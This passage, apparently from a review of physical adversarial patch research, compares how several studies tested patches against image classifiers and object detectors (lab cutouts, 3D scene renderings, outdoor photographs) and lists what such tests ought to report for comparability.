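*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (November 2025) tested patches in a laboratory by displaying them on a screen in front of six life-size cardboard cutouts of celebrities. The team varied the distance from 2 to 9 meters and the angle by up to 45 degrees to the side and 20 degrees up or down. They used a black screen and random noise as controls, and averaged the detector's highest score in each frame instead of reporting an attack success rate (ASR).

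The team's patches mostly beat an older one, but the results were erratic, with large jumps between neighboring distances. In further tests on real people, the patches usually failed when the person turned or changed position. The protocol leaves out ink, cloth, sunlight and vehicles.

*AdvScene*, from May 2026, tests patches in 3D copies of real places. The team checked its renderings against photographs of patches on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. The overall attack success rate (ASR) was 45.26 percent in the photographs and 45.96 percent in the renderings from the same positions.

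That close match hides larger errors, because overestimates at long range partly canceled underestimates elsewhere. At 3 meters or more, with the camera nearly straight on, the ASR was 24.70 percent in photographs but 42.17 percent in renderings. The method was still much more accurate than pasting the patch onto a picture. Within 1 meter and at steep angles, the real patches succeeded in 0.19 percent of photographs. The 3D copy predicted zero, and pasting predicted 59.85 percent.

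The physical check used an image classifier, which gives the whole picture one label, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is for object detectors. The team later simulated attacks on two detectors in 87 places but didn't photograph patches there. The team left changes in light and weather, printing errors and flexible surfaces to future work.

None of the four covers full-body clothing or whole vehicles outdoors. *APRICOT* comes closest in one respect, because it contains real outdoor photographs of printed patterns. Extending it would require people to wear the garments in many places and, for vehicles, teams to share wrapped cars or at least photographs of them.

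### What to report

Publishing the raw photographs would solve the problem of outdated detectors. A team in 2028 could run a new detector on pictures of a 2026 wrap, even though it couldn't rebuild the wrap and photograph it in the same weather. This has already worked with the photographs from *APRICOT*. For *Segment and Complete* (2021), another team added exact outlines and more accurate boxes to them and used them to test a defense. Blurring the wearers' faces may change a detector's scores, so the team publishing the pictures should score them before and after blurring.

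Two tests would be much easier to compare if both reported the following:

- the object, its scale, the parts left uncovered and any changes made to fit the texture
- the texture file, printer, material, print size and measured colors
- the camera, lens, exposure settings and position for every photograph
- the detector's code version, exact weights, class list and input size
- the confidence and IoU thresholds, the treatment of wrong labels and which photographs count toward the ASR
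- the number of photographs and misses at each position for the plain object, the random pattern and the camouflage, including detectors on which the attack failed
- every box the detector drew, with its label and score, down to a confidence of 0.01
- the original, full-size photographs with the true boxes, under a license that lets other teams run new detectors on them
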